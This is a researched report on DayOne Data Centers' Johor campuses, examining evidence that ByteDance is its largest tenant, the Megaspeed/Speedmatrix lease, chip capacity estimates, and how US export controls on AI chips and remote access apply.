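# ByteDance and other reported tenants of DayOne's data centres in Johor

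## How a data centre in Johor comes to serve a Chinese company

DayOne Data Centers is a Singapore-based company that builds and runs large data centres in Asia and Europe, including two big campuses in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. In October 2026, it disclosed that a single unnamed customer supplied almost 70% of its revenue, and The Information, a US technology news outlet, identified that customer as ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese companies have used data centres in countries such as Malaysia to get access to those chips without importing them.

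DayOne (2026) announced on 5 October that it had filed for a US listing, in which it plans to sell shares. The filing is a Form F-1, a registration document that includes a prospectus and that a foreign company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before listing its shares. In it, DayOne describes its contracts and shareholders but does not name its largest customer.

The American restrictions on chips are export controls, which require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain countries or companies. Because these controls depend on where a chip goes and who receives it, a data centre's location and tenant matter a good deal.

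### From GDS to DayOne

DayOne grew out of GDS Holdings, a Chinese company that runs more than a hundred data centres, largely for China's internet and cloud companies. GDS bought land at Nusajaya Tech Park in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam in 2021, according to DayOne's *About us*. Construction at Nusajaya began in April 2022. William Huang, the founder and chairman of GDS, said the location would be "great for existing GDS customers looking to expand in the region", according to *GDS Holdings ‘Breaks Ground’ On Hyperscale Data Centre Campus In Johor, Malaysia* (2022), an announcement by Malaysia's investment agency, MIDA. Since most of those customers were Chinese, Chinese tenants were presumably part of the plan from the start.

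In May 2022 GDS registered a separate company, GDS International, in the Cayman Islands to hold its sites outside mainland China. The company, later renamed DayOne, had its headquarters in Singapore. The Nusajaya campus opened in August 2023 with three buildings and 69.5 megawatts (MW) of power for computers. Operators measure a data centre by the power it can supply to its computers, because that limits how much computing it can hold. Huang was already courting AI customers. At the opening, he predicted that the campus would help the region become "a world-class AI computing hub", according to Digital News Asia's *China's GDS launches Nusajaya Tech Park Data Center Campus in Johor* (2023).

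A second Johor campus, at Kempas Tech Park, followed in 2024, while Nusajaya kept growing. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates the computing power of Nusajaya's second phase, which has ten buildings, at 473 MW in October 2026, nearly seven times that of the phase that opened in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group, bases its estimates on satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. DayOne has sites from Finland to Japan, but Malaysia brought in 81.5% of its revenue in 2025 and 87.0% in the first half of 2026, according to 金融界's *字节御用数据中心，要IPO了* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the prospectus. In October 2026, seven banks lent a further 15 billion ringgit (about $3.7 billion) for the Johor expansion, doubling the financing available there, according to Hsiao's *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (2026).

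GDS lost its majority in GDS International, which was renamed DayOne on 1 January 2025, as the company sold new shares to outsiders. GDS held about 52.7% after the first funding round in 2024. A second round cut its holding to 35.6% by the end of that year, and GDS stopped including the business in its consolidated accounts. The third round closed at $4.5 billion in June 2026. DoNews' *万国数据474亿有息负债压顶，靠DayOne赚了30亿、AI算力爆发主营利润却下滑* describes DayOne's buyback of $385 million of its shares from GDS during that round. GDS now owns about 19.4%. Entities related to the investment firms Coatue, of New York, and Hillhouse, which began in Beijing, own about 19.5% each.

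On these figures, GDS cannot control DayOne through its shareholding alone, and DayOne (2026) calls itself "independent". This does not show that Chinese influence has gone. Huang chairs the boards of both companies. DayOne also attributed part of its recent losses to the cost of ending a customer-support arrangement with GDS, so the two businesses remained linked for some time after the name change. The GDS and Hillhouse stakes add up to roughly 39%, but the total would matter only if the two separate investors acted together, and a firm's origins are poor evidence of that. Asia Tech Review's *DayOne* (2026) treats the company as a possible model for Chinese businesses that want foreign capital, but argues that the model works only "if the separation with GDS is real" and suggests that Huang may have to give up any role.

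A data centre operator's tenants need not come from the same country as its owners. Bridge Data Centres, another operator in Johor, belongs to the American investment firm Bain Capital, and ByteDance is reportedly the main tenant at one of its sites. An operator with Chinese shareholders may likewise have American tenants.

### Why Johor

Much of the explanation lies in Singapore, where the government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they threatened to take too much of the island's land, electricity and water. It resumed in 2022 under stricter conditions and has since allocated capacity by application. DayOne was one of four operators chosen in the pilot round, and the resulting data centre is small, at about 20 MW. *DayOne breaks ground on first Singapore data center*, from Singapore's Economic Development Board, presents it as the anchor of a strategy that links Singapore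 to Johor and Indonesia's Riau Islands.

Singapore was hardly more generous in the next round, in August 2026, when it divided 200 MW equally among four other companies and required each to draw at least half its electricity from green sources. Plans announced in Johor at about that time came to 2,486 MW, about twelve times as much. The comparison comes from *再过半年，东南亚最大的机房群就不在新加坡了* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 that relies largely on figures from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield and the ratings agency Fitch.

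Costs also favour Johor. Industrial land sells for $600 to $900 per square foot in Singapore and $17 to $33 in Johor, according to figures 虎嗅网 collected. A kilowatt-hour of electricity costs 18 to 28 US cents in Singapore and 10 to 12 in Johor. The gap in land prices is larger, but an operator buys land once and pays for electricity for decades, so the cheaper power may well save more over the life of a lease. Malaysia's national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, has also shortened the wait for a grid connection from 36 months to as little as 12. Qualifying companies in the special economic zone that Johor shares with Singapore can pay corporate tax of 5% for up to fifteen years.

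None of this would help much if Johor were remote, but the centre of its capital is about 30 kilometres from the centre of Singapore, and a signal between Nusajaya and Singapore takes less than 5 milliseconds. How much this closeness matters depends on the work. Training an AI model means running enormous quantities of data through it to create or improve it, often for weeks. Nobody is waiting for an immediate reply, so the chips can be wherever power is cheap. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, and a nearby data centre can answer them faster. Johor suits both, as well as ordinary work such as delivering video.

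### What a tenant rents

DayOne rents out space, power and cooling by the megawatt under long contracts called wholesale leases, and customers install their own computers. Its customers are few and very large.

DayOne usually starts with a customer's requirements, then secures land and power, builds the data centre, and recovers the money through fees over the life of the contract, according to 郑 (2026) in *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？*. DayOne is responsible for the building, the electrical plant and the cooling system. It makes many of the parts as modules in factories, which shortens delivery to between 8.5 and 12 months, according to 凤凰网's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), another summary of the prospectus. Tenants can bargain over the specification. An industry expert on a Goldman Sachs call, cited by 虎嗅网, described Chinese customers in the region as unusually sensitive to price and willing to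 give up some backup power, including diesel generators, in exchange for a lower price.

Once a hall is ready, the tenant installs and operates its own servers. DayOne's staff maintain the building and must meet an agreed standard of service. The lease gives them no say in what the tenant runs on its servers.

Contracts generally last 10 to 15 years on "take-or-pay" terms, which means the tenant owes the agreed fee whether or not it uses the capacity. DayOne usually charges separately for electricity, passing on the cost of what the tenant uses. 虎嗅网 gives wholesale rents of $90 to $130 per kilowatt a month for ordinary large customers and $200 to $250 for AI work. At those rates, a 10 MW hall would cost its tenant roughly $1 million a month, or $2 million or more if it housed AI servers.

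Take-or-pay terms, under which a tenant pays for capacity whether or not it uses it, explain why banks will lend so much against unfinished buildings. They also make rent a poor measure of how much computing a tenant does, and electricity use would be a much better one. By March 2026 Tenaga Nasional had connected data centres across Malaysia with a combined maximum demand of 4,500 MW, but their actual load was 1,054 MW. Much of that gap arises because a new hall commonly takes six months to a year to fill.

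Because of the same delay, the size of one company's business can be measured in several ways. Booked capacity is what customers have committed to rent, in-service capacity is what is built and ready, and billed capacity is what customers are already paying for. Across all its countries, DayOne was billing for 666 MW at the end of June 2026. In September it had 962 MW in service, another 1,328 MW under construction, and about 2.3 GW booked. The capacity in service and under construction adds up to almost exactly the booked figure, which suggests that DayOne starts building little without a customer, although the company advertises on its website that it "builds ahead of demand".

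### Leasing a hall, or renting the chips inside it

A Chinese company can sign a wholesale lease itself or through a foreign subsidiary. It then has to supply the hall with servers, and in the simplest case it owns the chips in them. If those are advanced American chips, export controls apply most directly to their sale to the company or its subsidiary. DayOne knows who the tenant is, how many megawatts it has leased and how much electricity it uses. Normally, only the tenant, whose engineers operate the servers, knows whether they are being used to train a model, answer users' requests or sort videos.

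The company can also rent chips from a neocloud instead of leasing data centre space and supplying the chips itself. A neocloud buys AI chips, houses them in a data centre and rents out their use over a network. This allows remote access, which means using chips in another country without bringing them into one's own. A customer in Beijing, for example, can use chips that stay in Johor. The neocloud owns or finances the hardware and is the landlord's tenant. It knows who its customer is and how many chips that customer has rented, but not necessarily what the customer does with them. DayOne deals with the neocloud, so DayOne's contracts need not name the Chinese user.

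Layers of this kind are common in the industry and need not involve China. On Batam, DayOne is providing the building for Firmus, an Australian AI infrastructure company that plans to install at least 170,000 advanced server chips there. 金融界 cites earlier reports that Meta, the American owner of Facebook, will be the main user.

Many neoclouds in Southeast Asia have given Chinese customers remote access to advanced Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). A unit of one of them, the Singaporean company Megaspeed, rented 18 MW from DayOne, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter. DayOne therefore appears to have had a tenant in this business, in addition to any capacity it lets directly to Chinese companies.

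The two arrangements look the same in satellite photographs because they use the same buildings and cooling plant. Epoch AI estimates that the second phase at Nusajaya has computing power equal to about 584,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI hardware, and lists the owner of the chips there as unknown.

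## Who the tenants are and how much they rent

DayOne does not publish a list of its tenants. The firmest evidence about them is in its prospectus, which gives the share of revenue that comes from each of its two biggest customers. DayOne had to tell prospective investors how much it depends on its biggest customers.

### The customer in the prospectus

The largest customer supplied 69.4% of DayOne's revenue in 2025 and 69.2% in the first half of 2026, according to 郑's account of the prospectus. DayOne's revenue in 2025 was $484 million, so this customer paid about $336 million. In the first half of 2026 it paid about $354 million of DayOne's $512 million revenue, more than in all of 2025. DayOne's total revenue in the first half of 2025 was $151.5 million, as Young and Loke reported in *Singapore data centre operator DayOne opts for US IPO* (2026).

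This is a heavy dependence even for a business with few customers. GDS also relies on large internet companies, but its biggest customer accounted for only about 30% of its revenue between 2023 and 2025, according to 金融界.

DayOne describes the unnamed customer as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. This anonymity is normal, because US accounting rules require a company to disclose how much it earns from any customer that supplies 10% or more of its revenue, but do not require it to name the customer. Nscale, a London neocloud that was also preparing to list its shares, left its biggest customer unnamed in its filing too. The Financial Times reported that this customer was ByteDance, which supplied nearly 75% of Nscale's sales in 2025 by renting 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway (Dina, 2026, *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*). ByteDance's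 use is counted in chips because Nscale rents out chips, whereas the equivalent figure for DayOne's largest customer is in megawatts.

### The case that it is ByteDance

The Information's sources for identifying ByteDance were unnamed people familiar with the matter. The identification is therefore less well supported than the revenue figures, for which DayOne is legally responsible. But several other facts also suggest that it is correct.

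DayOne's own description fits very few companies. Google and Meta both run short-video services, but few people would describe either company that way, and Kuaishou, the other large Chinese short-video company, has most of its users in China. According to 金融界, ByteDance first appeared among the customers of GDS, DayOne's founder, in 2020, a year before GDS bought its land in Johor. GDS was opening halls in Southeast Asia just as ByteDance came to need them. In 2022, when GDS set up its international company, spending by users of TikTok's shopping service in the region more than quadrupled to $4.4 billion.

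The best supporting evidence comes from Finland. Since 2025 TikTok has announced two data centres there, in Kouvola and Lahti, at a total cost of €2 billion, as part of its response to European rules on personal data. DayOne says in the prospectus that it has developed 281 MW at two campuses in the same towns since 2025, and that customers have booked all of it. This match makes it very likely that ByteDance is a DayOne customer. DayOne may not house all of TikTok's computers in Finland, because TikTok also works with Hyperco, a Finnish developer. The match alone does not show that ByteDance is DayOne's largest customer, since Finland has so far brought in little of DayOne's revenue, but there is no other obvious candidate with a leading short-video platform.

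The day after the filing, the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics also listed DayOne among ByteDance's partners in Singapore and Finland, according to 凤凰网's *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026). It gave no figures and no source for the connection. Most of the other coverage that names ByteDance as the largest customer, including the Chinese summaries of the prospectus, credits The Information, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

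Neither DayOne nor ByteDance appears to have confirmed or denied the identification. The accounts by 郑, 金融界 and 凤凰网 include no comment on it from either company. Datacenter Dynamics asked ByteDance for comment on its data centres in general, and the Chinese summary of its article includes no reply. Bloomberg's *DayOne Data Centers Said to Near Confidential US IPO Filing* (2026) reported in March that DayOne had not responded to a request for comment, but that request concerned its planned listing, not its tenants. The lack of comment is weak evidence either way, because US securities rules discourage companies from talking freely while they are registering shares, and ByteDance, as a private company, has no duty to publish its leases.

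### How much of it is in Johor

By September 2026 ByteDance had committed to rent 838 MW from DayOne to deliver video and process online purchases, according to a report by The Information relayed by 凤凰网. That capacity is spread across Malaysia, Thailand and Finland, and some of it may be unfinished, so ByteDance's presence in Johor is smaller than 838 MW.

There is no public figure for how much ByteDance has booked in Johor alone. If 281 MW is all the capacity DayOne has in Finland, ByteDance cannot have booked more than that there, so at least 557 MW of its bookings must be in Malaysia and Thailand. The split between the two countries is unclear. DayOne has broken ground on a Thai campus at Chonburi that it hopes to expand to 1 GW, and ByteDance could have booked much of it.

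Revenue is a better guide to where the largest customer has rented so far. In the first half of 2026, 13% of DayOne's revenue came from outside Malaysia. Even if the largest customer paid all of that, the rest of its payments, about 56% of DayOne's revenue, were for Malaysian sites. That is at least $288 million in six months, or four-fifths of what the customer paid. DayOne counts both Johor and greater Kuala Lumpur among its markets, but Johor is the only Malaysian location among its working sites in ServerNews' *DayOne в ходе подготовки к IPO объявила о планаха более чем вдвое* (2026), a Russian summary of Datacenter Dynamics' report on the filing. Most of the $288 million was therefore presumably rent for Johor.

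On the same figures, the largest customer supplied between 65% and 80% of DayOne's Malaysian revenue. According to Epoch AI, DayOne reported 390 MW in service for all tenants in Johor on 30 January 2026. If every tenant there paid a similar rent per megawatt, the largest customer would have had roughly 250 to 310 MW. The true figure could fall outside that range, since AI halls cost more to rent than ordinary ones. The customer's capacity has probably risen since January, because Epoch AI estimates that four more buildings at Nusajaya were working by October.

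### A third of the bookings and two-thirds of the revenue

DayOne's customers had booked about 2.3 GW in total by September, and ByteDance's 838 MW was about 36% of that. ByteDance supplies a larger share of revenue, 69%, mostly because of timing, since a booking brings in no rent until DayOne hands over the hall.

ByteDance was an early customer, and many of its halls are finished. Much of the other demand is new. DayOne reported bookings of about 1 GW in January 2026 and more than 1.5 GW by June, according to Mingtiandi, a news site that covers Asian property, and the total then grew by about another 800 MW in roughly three months. DayOne can't yet be collecting rent on much of the capacity that customers booked this year. For example, DayOne and Firmus announced the Batam project, a 360 MW campus for Firmus, in June.

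If every megawatt DayOne was billing for at the end of June earned the same revenue, ByteDance would have been paying for about 460 of the 666 MW, which is 55% of what it has booked. All the other customers together would have been paying for about 205 MW, or 14% of their bookings. This assumption is rough, because a hall that opened in June contributed only a few weeks' rent to the half-year, and a tenant with busy servers pays DayOne more for electricity than one with a half-empty hall. Even so, unusual pricing isn't needed to explain the gap.

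ByteDance's share of revenue should therefore fall as the other tenants' halls open. The Information reported something similar, but Chinese accounts of its report differ on which share will fall below 50%. 金融界 says it is ByteDance's share of revenue from contracts for 2027, while 凤凰网 says it is its share of total commitments. The first would be a real change from 69%, but the second would add little, because ByteDance already accounts for well under half of the megawatts booked.

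The capacity figures from the autumn need some sorting out as well. They cover all of DayOne's countries.

| Date | Booked | In service | Billed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | – | – | 213 MW |
| January 2026 | about 1 GW | – | – |
| June 2026 | over 1.5 GW | 675 MW | 666 MW |
| September 2026 | about 2.3 GW | 962 MW | – |
| 14 October 2026 | 2.3 GW | – | over 1 GW |

The difference between the last two rows is probably due to capacity that DayOne added between the two dates. It had 962 MW in service on 20 September, and DayOne (2026) announced on 14 October that its billings had passed 1 GW. DayOne had brought 287 MW into service between June and 20 September, which is at least 2.5 MW a day. At that rate it would have added another 60 MW or more by 14 October, enough to pass 1 GW.

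In June, DayOne was billing for about 99% of its capacity in service, which suggests that tenants start paying almost as soon as a hall is ready. Rent from the remaining bookings will take longer. DayOne expects to finish the 1.3 GW now under construction by December 2028, according to ServerNews, so ByteDance may not have all of its 838 MW for another two years.

### Oracle and the smaller tenants

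DayOne's second-largest customer supplied about $60 million of revenue in 2025 (12.3% of the total) and about $77 million in the first half of 2026 (15.1%). Press reports identify it as Oracle, the American software and cloud company. DayOne announced a partnership with Oracle in 2025, which makes this identification more credible than most that rely on press reports.

None of the reports on Oracle's tenancy connects it with TikTok, although TikTok's American service runs in Oracle's data centres in Texas. Oracle rents out computing to many companies and has its own reasons to want capacity near Singapore, so the Texas arrangement is not enough reason to add Oracle's share of DayOne's revenue to ByteDance's. If Oracle were renting the space on TikTok's behalf, as much as 84% of DayOne's revenue could depend directly or indirectly on ByteDance's business.

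The other tenants are few, and together they accounted for about 16% of revenue, or $80 million, in the first half of 2026. 金融界 attributes most of the 2.3 GW of bookings to seven large customers, and 凤凰网 gives a range of seven to 15. Neocloud tenants such as the Megaspeed unit, with 18 MW, could only have been a small part of DayOne's business.

Other Chinese companies may be among these smaller tenants. Tencent and Alibaba have been customers of GDS since 2014, and both have cloud businesses in Southeast Asia. But accounts of the prospectus do not identify either as a DayOne tenant, and the revenue figures make it unlikely that another Chinese company rents nearly as much as ByteDance. DayOne could gain another large Chinese tenant as it fills the halls it is now building, since the customers for most of the new bookings are not public.

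### ByteDance's other landlord in Johor

Some reports about "ByteDance's data centre in Johor" concern Bridge Data Centres, which also rents to ByteDance, rather than DayOne. ByteDance's role as Bridge's anchor tenant, the large customer whose lease gets a project started, became public in 2022. Bridge's owner is not among DayOne's main shareholders.

A report about chips or electricity at Bridge's campus is not evidence about Nusajaya or Kempas. The 838 MW covers only what ByteDance has booked from DayOne, so ByteDance's total capacity in Johor, including what it has at Bridge, must be larger.

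ByteDance also rents from several landlords in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that it takes up about a fifth of the country's 24 GW of data-centre capacity, almost all of it leased, according to 凤凰网. That would be nearly 5 GW. ByteDance's bookings with DayOne in all three countries, including halls still under construction, come to a little over a sixth of that.

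## What the tenants compute there and what DayOne can know

The Information described ByteDance's 838 MW at DayOne as serving video and online purchases. That capacity is spread across sites in three countries, so the mix in Johor could be different. None of the Chinese accounts of the prospectus mentions ByteDance training AI models in a DayOne building, but it may still do so, because a short-video service depends heavily on AI.

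### Why video, chatbots and training can share a site

When someone opens TikTok, a recommendation system narrows an enormous catalogue of videos to a short list. A larger model then scores each video on the list by how likely the person is to watch it, share it or buy something from it. This is inference, and it repeats every few swipes. Tastes change quickly, so companies keep retraining these models on what users have just watched. Other models translate captions, look for banned material and flag suspicious payments. A data hall that provides video services can therefore hold AI chips that do both training and inference, next to ordinary servers that store and compress the videos.

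Companies train and run chatbots on much the same hardware. To train a large language model, a company links thousands of chips and runs them as one machine for weeks. To answer users, it loads copies of the finished model onto small groups of chips that work independently. It can switch chips from one job to the other, for instance by training at night when fewer people are asking questions. Training needs a faster network between the chips, which the tenant installs. The landlord supplies power and cooling, and both jobs need a great deal of each.

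The clearest physical difference is between AI hardware of any kind and ordinary servers. A rack (cabinet) of ordinary servers typically draws around 10 kilowatts (kW), while a rack of Nvidia's recent AI chips can draw more than 100 kW and needs liquid cooling. DayOne's prospectus describes its campuses as high-density and AI-ready, according to 凤凰网. DayOne can therefore presumably house such racks, but this description doesn't show whether ByteDance has installed any there.

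DayOne's revenue is a rough and inconclusive check. If DayOne had billed for all 666 MW throughout the first half of 2026, its revenue of $512 million would come to about $128 per kilowatt a month. The true average must have been higher, because DayOne only started billing for some of that capacity during those months. That would put it at or above the top of 虎嗅网's range for ordinary customers, which might suggest that some tenants were paying AI rates. But the revenue includes electricity. At Johor's prices, a hall running at full load would use about $80 of electricity per kilowatt each month, so a campus of busy but ordinary servers could produce the same average.

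### Aolani's chips, and how many fit in a megawatt

The most detailed report of ByteDance's AI computing in Malaysia appeared in the Wall Street Journal in March 2026. It described about 500 Nvidia systems there for ByteDance's use, with 36,000 B200 chips in total. Aolani Cloud, a neocloud, owns the hardware, which cost more than $2.5 billion.

This is remote access on a very large scale, but it was not necessarily illegal. Until recently, Chinese companies could use advanced chips through overseas data centres and cloud contracts that US rules did not fully cover, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation.

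There is no good reason to think these chips are in a DayOne building. None of the accounts of DayOne's tenants mentions Aolani, and Malaysia has many other data-centre operators, including ByteDance's other landlord, Bridge Data Centres. Aolani could still be one of DayOne's smaller customers, since most of those are unidentified.

The deployment still helps estimate how many chips DayOne's capacity could power. Dividing the Batam project's 360 MW by the 170,000 or more chips that 金融界 reports gives at most about 2.1 kW per chip. A B200 chip itself draws a little over 1 kW, and the rest goes to the surrounding processors, memory and network equipment, and perhaps to cooling. At about 2 kW per chip, the reported capacities could power the following numbers of chips.

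| Capacity | Megawatts | AI chips at 2 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| Aolani's chips for ByteDance | 72 | 36,000 |
| Speedmatrix's lease from DayOne | 18 | 9,000 |
| Nusajaya's second phase, all tenants | 473 | about 236,000 |
| ByteDance's DayOne bookings, all countries | 838 | about 420,000 |

The first row gives the power needed for a reported number of chips, while the other rows give the most chips that a given amount of power could run. ByteDance would have 420,000 chips at DayOne only if it filled every hall with AI hardware, including the halls DayOne has yet to finish, and no report says that it has or will. The whole Aolani deployment would fit into less than a tenth of ByteDance's bookings, so halls used mainly for video and shopping could still contain a large AI cluster.

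Epoch AI's figure for Nusajaya's second phase, equal to about 584,000 H100 chips, is consistent with the table. The H100 is an older chip, and the two figures agree if each recent chip has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100.

### Megaspeed and its unit Speedmatrix

DayOne's best-documented link to a neocloud with Chinese customers is much smaller. Speedmatrix, a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, rented 18 MW from DayOne. On 3 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that DayOne was ending the contracts (*DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*).

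The US government put Megaspeed and its units on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November. Listed companies need a US licence to buy AI chips and other advanced American technology. According to Bloomberg's sources, DayOne began contacting its lenders the day after the listing and told them it would formally end its relationship with Megaspeed within 90 days, by about late February 2027. The US government had given data-centre operators in Malaysia and some other countries the same 90 days to obtain licences under its new restrictions.

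Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and DayOne did not respond to its request for comment. Reuters' *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says the agency could not immediately verify the account. The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026) relies on the same sources, so it adds no independent confirmation. Still, Bloomberg's report is unusually specific about dates, capacity and what DayOne told its banks, and DayOne has not publicly disputed it.

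The central allegation against Megaspeed is that it diverted Nvidia chips into China, which would violate US export controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including the export controls. It also says Alice Huang, who once controlled the company, left in August 2025. The case became far more prominent in November 2026, when reports of a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led to his resignation. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. The company says it is cooperating with congressional investigations and that its policy is to follow US export restrictions.

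Much of the public information about Megaspeed's customers comes from internal records that Reuters reviewed. The records cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, nominally worth about $13.3 billion. The real business was probably smaller, because that total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, as The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains. Reuters could not establish which deals went through.

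The customer in the largest entries is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems and an order worth $1.52 billion for another 440. Both amended an agreement for Megaspeed to supply computing power until March 2028, so Apex was renting the use of hardware that Megaspeed kept. The United States blacklisted Apex on the same day as Megaspeed. Alibaba disputes that decision and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

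A matching number in the records may link Alibaba to Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips for $547 million, and a separate entry describes a $445 million agreement with Apex for 2,248 computing modules. The match suggests that Speedmatrix bought the servers to serve Apex, although Reuters does not draw that conclusion. According to a caption in The Business Times, The New York Times has also reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, but at a data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL.

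Speedmatrix's other orders also point to sites beyond DayOne's. It recorded orders for about 6,500 servers with H100 or H200 chips, at roughly $245,000 each. Servers at that price normally hold eight chips and draw about 10 kW, so 6,500 of them would need about 65 MW. It also recorded orders for 249 modules of Nvidia's newer GB300, for $804 million. At $3.2 million each, these were almost certainly complete racks of 72 chips, which would need about another 36 MW. If Speedmatrix received everything it ordered, less than a fifth could have run in the 18 MW it rented from DayOne. The YTL agreement was for 96 MW, nearly enough for all of it.

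The records probably also include part of the DayOne lease. The Straits Times lists a $66 million Malaysian lease with GDS, which most likely means DayOne under its old name, GDS International. Megaspeed agreed to pay YTL $897 million over seven years, or about $111 per kilowatt a month. At that rate, $66 million would pay for 18 MW for less than three years, or about 7 MW for seven years. Either the lease was much shorter than DayOne's standard 10 to 15 years, or Speedmatrix signed for the rest of the space separately.

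None of this connects ByteDance with Megaspeed. The published extracts from the records do not name ByteDance as a customer, and Bloomberg does not say which chips were in Speedmatrix's space at DayOne or who used them. Alibaba is more likely than ByteDance to have used them, but Megaspeed had other projects and may have had other customers.

### What a landlord can observe

DayOne knows who the tenant is and how much electricity it uses, and it can also see much of the hardware. It runs the cooling, so its engineers know whether a hall has the liquid-cooled racks that recent AI chips need. Servers come through DayOne's gates, where its staff can record what enters and leaves. From this information alone, DayOne could probably tell which halls contain AI hardware and estimate the number of chips to within a factor of two.

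DayOne could learn a little more from the pattern of electricity use. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so a hall's consumption can swing by megawatts within seconds. Consumption during inference tends to follow users' waking hours. If it had detailed meters, DayOne could make a fair guess that a tenant was training a model, unless the tenant used batteries or software to smooth out the swings. It could not tell whether the model was a new chatbot or the latest version of a shopping recommender.

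DayOne also cannot normally identify a remote user. An engineer's instructions reach the servers as encrypted traffic over fibre-optic cable, whether the engineer is in Beijing or Singapore. Even a neocloud's customer list may show only a local subsidiary. Apex, for instance, is a Singaporean company, and someone would have to look up its owner to learn that it belongs to Alibaba.

A landlord is therefore better placed to detect smuggling than remote use. If a tenant secretly shipped its chips to China, the racks would have to be carried out and the hall's electricity use would fall. If the chips never arrived, the hall would use little electricity. Indonesian police who raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026, at the request of the United States, found unused racks and no Nvidia chips, according to a headline accompanying Bloomberg's report. Unused racks are ambiguous evidence, though,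 because new halls fill slowly. Bloomberg does not say that DayOne noticed anything unusual in Speedmatrix's space.

DayOne could learn more by asking its tenants, and a lease can oblige a tenant to disclose who owns and who uses the chips, to allow inspections, and to leave if a government blacklists it. The terms of DayOne's leases are not public, but its plan to remove Speedmatrix within 90 days suggests that it either had a right to terminate the lease or expected Speedmatrix to agree to leave.

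Lawyers who advise the industry increasingly tell operators to ask such questions. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU export controls and AI use restrictions in data center operations* (2025) advises them to understand who owns and uses the AI chips in their buildings, and to take at least reasonable steps to verify that those companies comply with the rules. Morgan Lewis' *Key US export controls considerations for global data center projects* (2026) treats such checks as a condition of access to controlled American technology. By June, regulators were paying more attention to whether companies were aware of risks from their customers and from later use of the technology, according to the same firm's *Global data center projects face expanding US national security scrutiny* (2026). The advice has a basis in law, though the firms that sell it have some reason to stress the danger. US export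 rules forbid anyone, including a landlord, to store or service a controlled item while knowing that someone has exported it illegally, and they count deliberately ignoring the signs as knowledge.

### What DayOne has said and done

DayOne has said very little in public about how it screens tenants. The accounts of its prospectus by 郑, 金融界 and 凤凰网 cover its revenue, debts and customers, but mention no statement on export controls or on checks of who uses the chips. The filing very probably discusses export controls, because a US prospectus has to set out the main risks to the business and they would be an obvious one for a company with DayOne's customers. Such passages warn investors about what might go wrong, but seldom describe a company's checks in much detail.

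The timing of DayOne's break with Speedmatrix is more informative. Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February 2026, after the US government began investigating the company. DayOne reportedly acted in late November, nine months later and one day after the blacklisting. If the lease in Megaspeed's records is DayOne's, Speedmatrix was already DayOne's tenant when Bridge acted. On the public record, DayOne waited for the government to act, though it may have made its own inquiries in between and found nothing, or decided that an investigation alone was not enough reason to break a contract.

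DayOne also had strong financial reasons to act once the government did. It owed $4.9 billion at the end of June, according to 金融界, and American banks that had lent to Bridge's Malaysian site tightened their loan documents after Bridge removed Megaspeed, to protect themselves against possible violations of US law. DayOne's plan to sell shares in the United States is now on hold. Bloomberg's sources say it may try again in 2027, but would first need to remove every link to Megaspeed to win investors back. Megaspeed is probably not the only cause of the delay. 郑 reported in October, a month before the blacklisting, that DayOne was already considering postponing the sale or cutting it from as much as $5 billion to $2.5–3 billion, as investors grew wary of data-centre companies in general.

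## How the reports bear on the dispute over Chinese AI computing abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally use advanced American chips in Malaysia as long as somebody else owned them. The United States had strict rules on shipping those chips to Chinese companies but very few on renting out their use. Members of Congress called this a loophole, and a new rule has closed much of it. How far the rule affects ByteDance at DayOne depends on who owns the chips there and what they run.

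### Shipping a chip and renting its use

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls and requires suppliers to get a licence to ship an advanced AI chip to China. BIS used to presume that it would refuse, but since January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has allowed case-by-case review for some chips. The most powerful chips remain off limits. The conditions printed in the Federal Register (2026) include a cap on shipments of a product to China and Macau, set at half of what the supplier ships to American users, and a requirement that the buyer screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

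Since late 2023, the licence requirement has also covered advanced chips for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the chips are sent. It therefore covers chips for a Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance. If ByteDance owns advanced American chips at DayOne, their supplier should have had a licence, unless the chips arrived in the few months between the opening of the Nusajaya campus and the start of that requirement.

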